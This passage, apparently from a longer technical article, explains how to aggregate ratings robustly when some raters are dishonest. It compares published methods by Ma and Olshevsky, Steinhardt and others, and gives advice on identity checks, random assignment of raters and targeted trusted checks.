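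This method requires an honest majority for the same reason that the permuted copies are a problem. Skills of −0.8 and −0.6 also have a product of 0.48, so raters who always give the opposite answer agree with each other as often as honest raters do. Telling the two groups apart requires assuming that most raters are better than chance.

The dishonest raters must also be well spread out. The method recovers the honest raters' skills if no rater has more than F dishonest partners and the network of comparisons has enough links between all its parts. With random assignment, the method can in theory tolerate a dishonest share of about 1/(2 log log n) among n raters. This share falls very slowly as n grows and is still about 16% for ten billion raters.

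The method often did better than this in experiments. Ma and Olshevsky took 17 public datasets of human answers, replaced some randomly chosen raters with dishonest ones, and compared their method with majority vote and other published methods. Theirs was the most accurate on all but one of the 17, a dataset whose ordinary raters were unreliable. On several large datasets, it was the only method that still worked when about half of the raters were dishonest. Without dishonest raters, other methods were sometimes better. In simulations, the most harmful attackers coordinated closely, held central positions in the network and gave some correct answers, though fewer than half.

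The approaches protect against different kinds of dishonesty.

| Approach | What dishonest raters may do | Trusted checks | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kleine Buening and colleagues | Misreport preferences for their own benefit | None | Each feature can vary independently |
| Wojtowicz and colleagues | Misreport preferences for their own benefit | None | Every question has two possible answers |
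| Ma and Olshevsky | Anything, if most raters are honest | None | Each honest rater is equally accurate on all questions |
| Steinhardt and colleagues | Anything, even as a majority | A number that does not depend on the size of the dataset | Honest raters make independent errors |

### Dividing effort between the defences

Identity checks should come first on an open platform, because every rule in the table gives more influence to someone with more accounts. With 100 honest raters and 400 false accounts, the honest share is 20%. If identity checks stop 250 of the false accounts, the share rises to 40%, and the number of ratings that Steinhardt and colleagues require falls by a factor of eight.

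Evaluators should also exclude raters who have a stake in the result. A company's judge should have no part in any comparison that includes the company's product, because a judge barred only from scoring that product can still give its rivals unfairly low scores.

Random assignment is easy when the evaluator controls who rates what. Suppose 50 of 1,000 raters are dishonest and each item normally gets 20 ratings. If raters choose their own items, all 50 can score item W and outnumber its 20 honest raters. If the evaluator assigns raters at random, on average one of W's 20 raters is dishonest, and the chance that a majority are dishonest is less than one in a billion. Random assignment doesn't help with a panel of five judges who all score every item. On review sites, where people choose what to rate, Ma and Olshevsky suggest asking users to rate some additional randomly chosen items.

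Trusted checks are expensive, so the evaluator should use them where they can change the decision. To choose between groups of raters, the evaluator should check items on which the groups disagree. If the main concern is which of two closely ranked items, W and X, is better, it is better to check those two directly. Some random checks are still useful because they can reveal a bias that all the raters share.

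The right rule depends on what the raters are deciding. The median works well for a single number, such as a risk limit, and majority vote works well for two options. With three or more items, no reasonable rule is fully strategyproof, but median rank and pairwise majority can withstand far more dishonest raters than the rank sum when there are many items. If one party could plausibly control enough raters to overturn the result under all of these rules, changing the rule will not help, and the evaluator should spend the remaining effort on identity checks and trusted checks.
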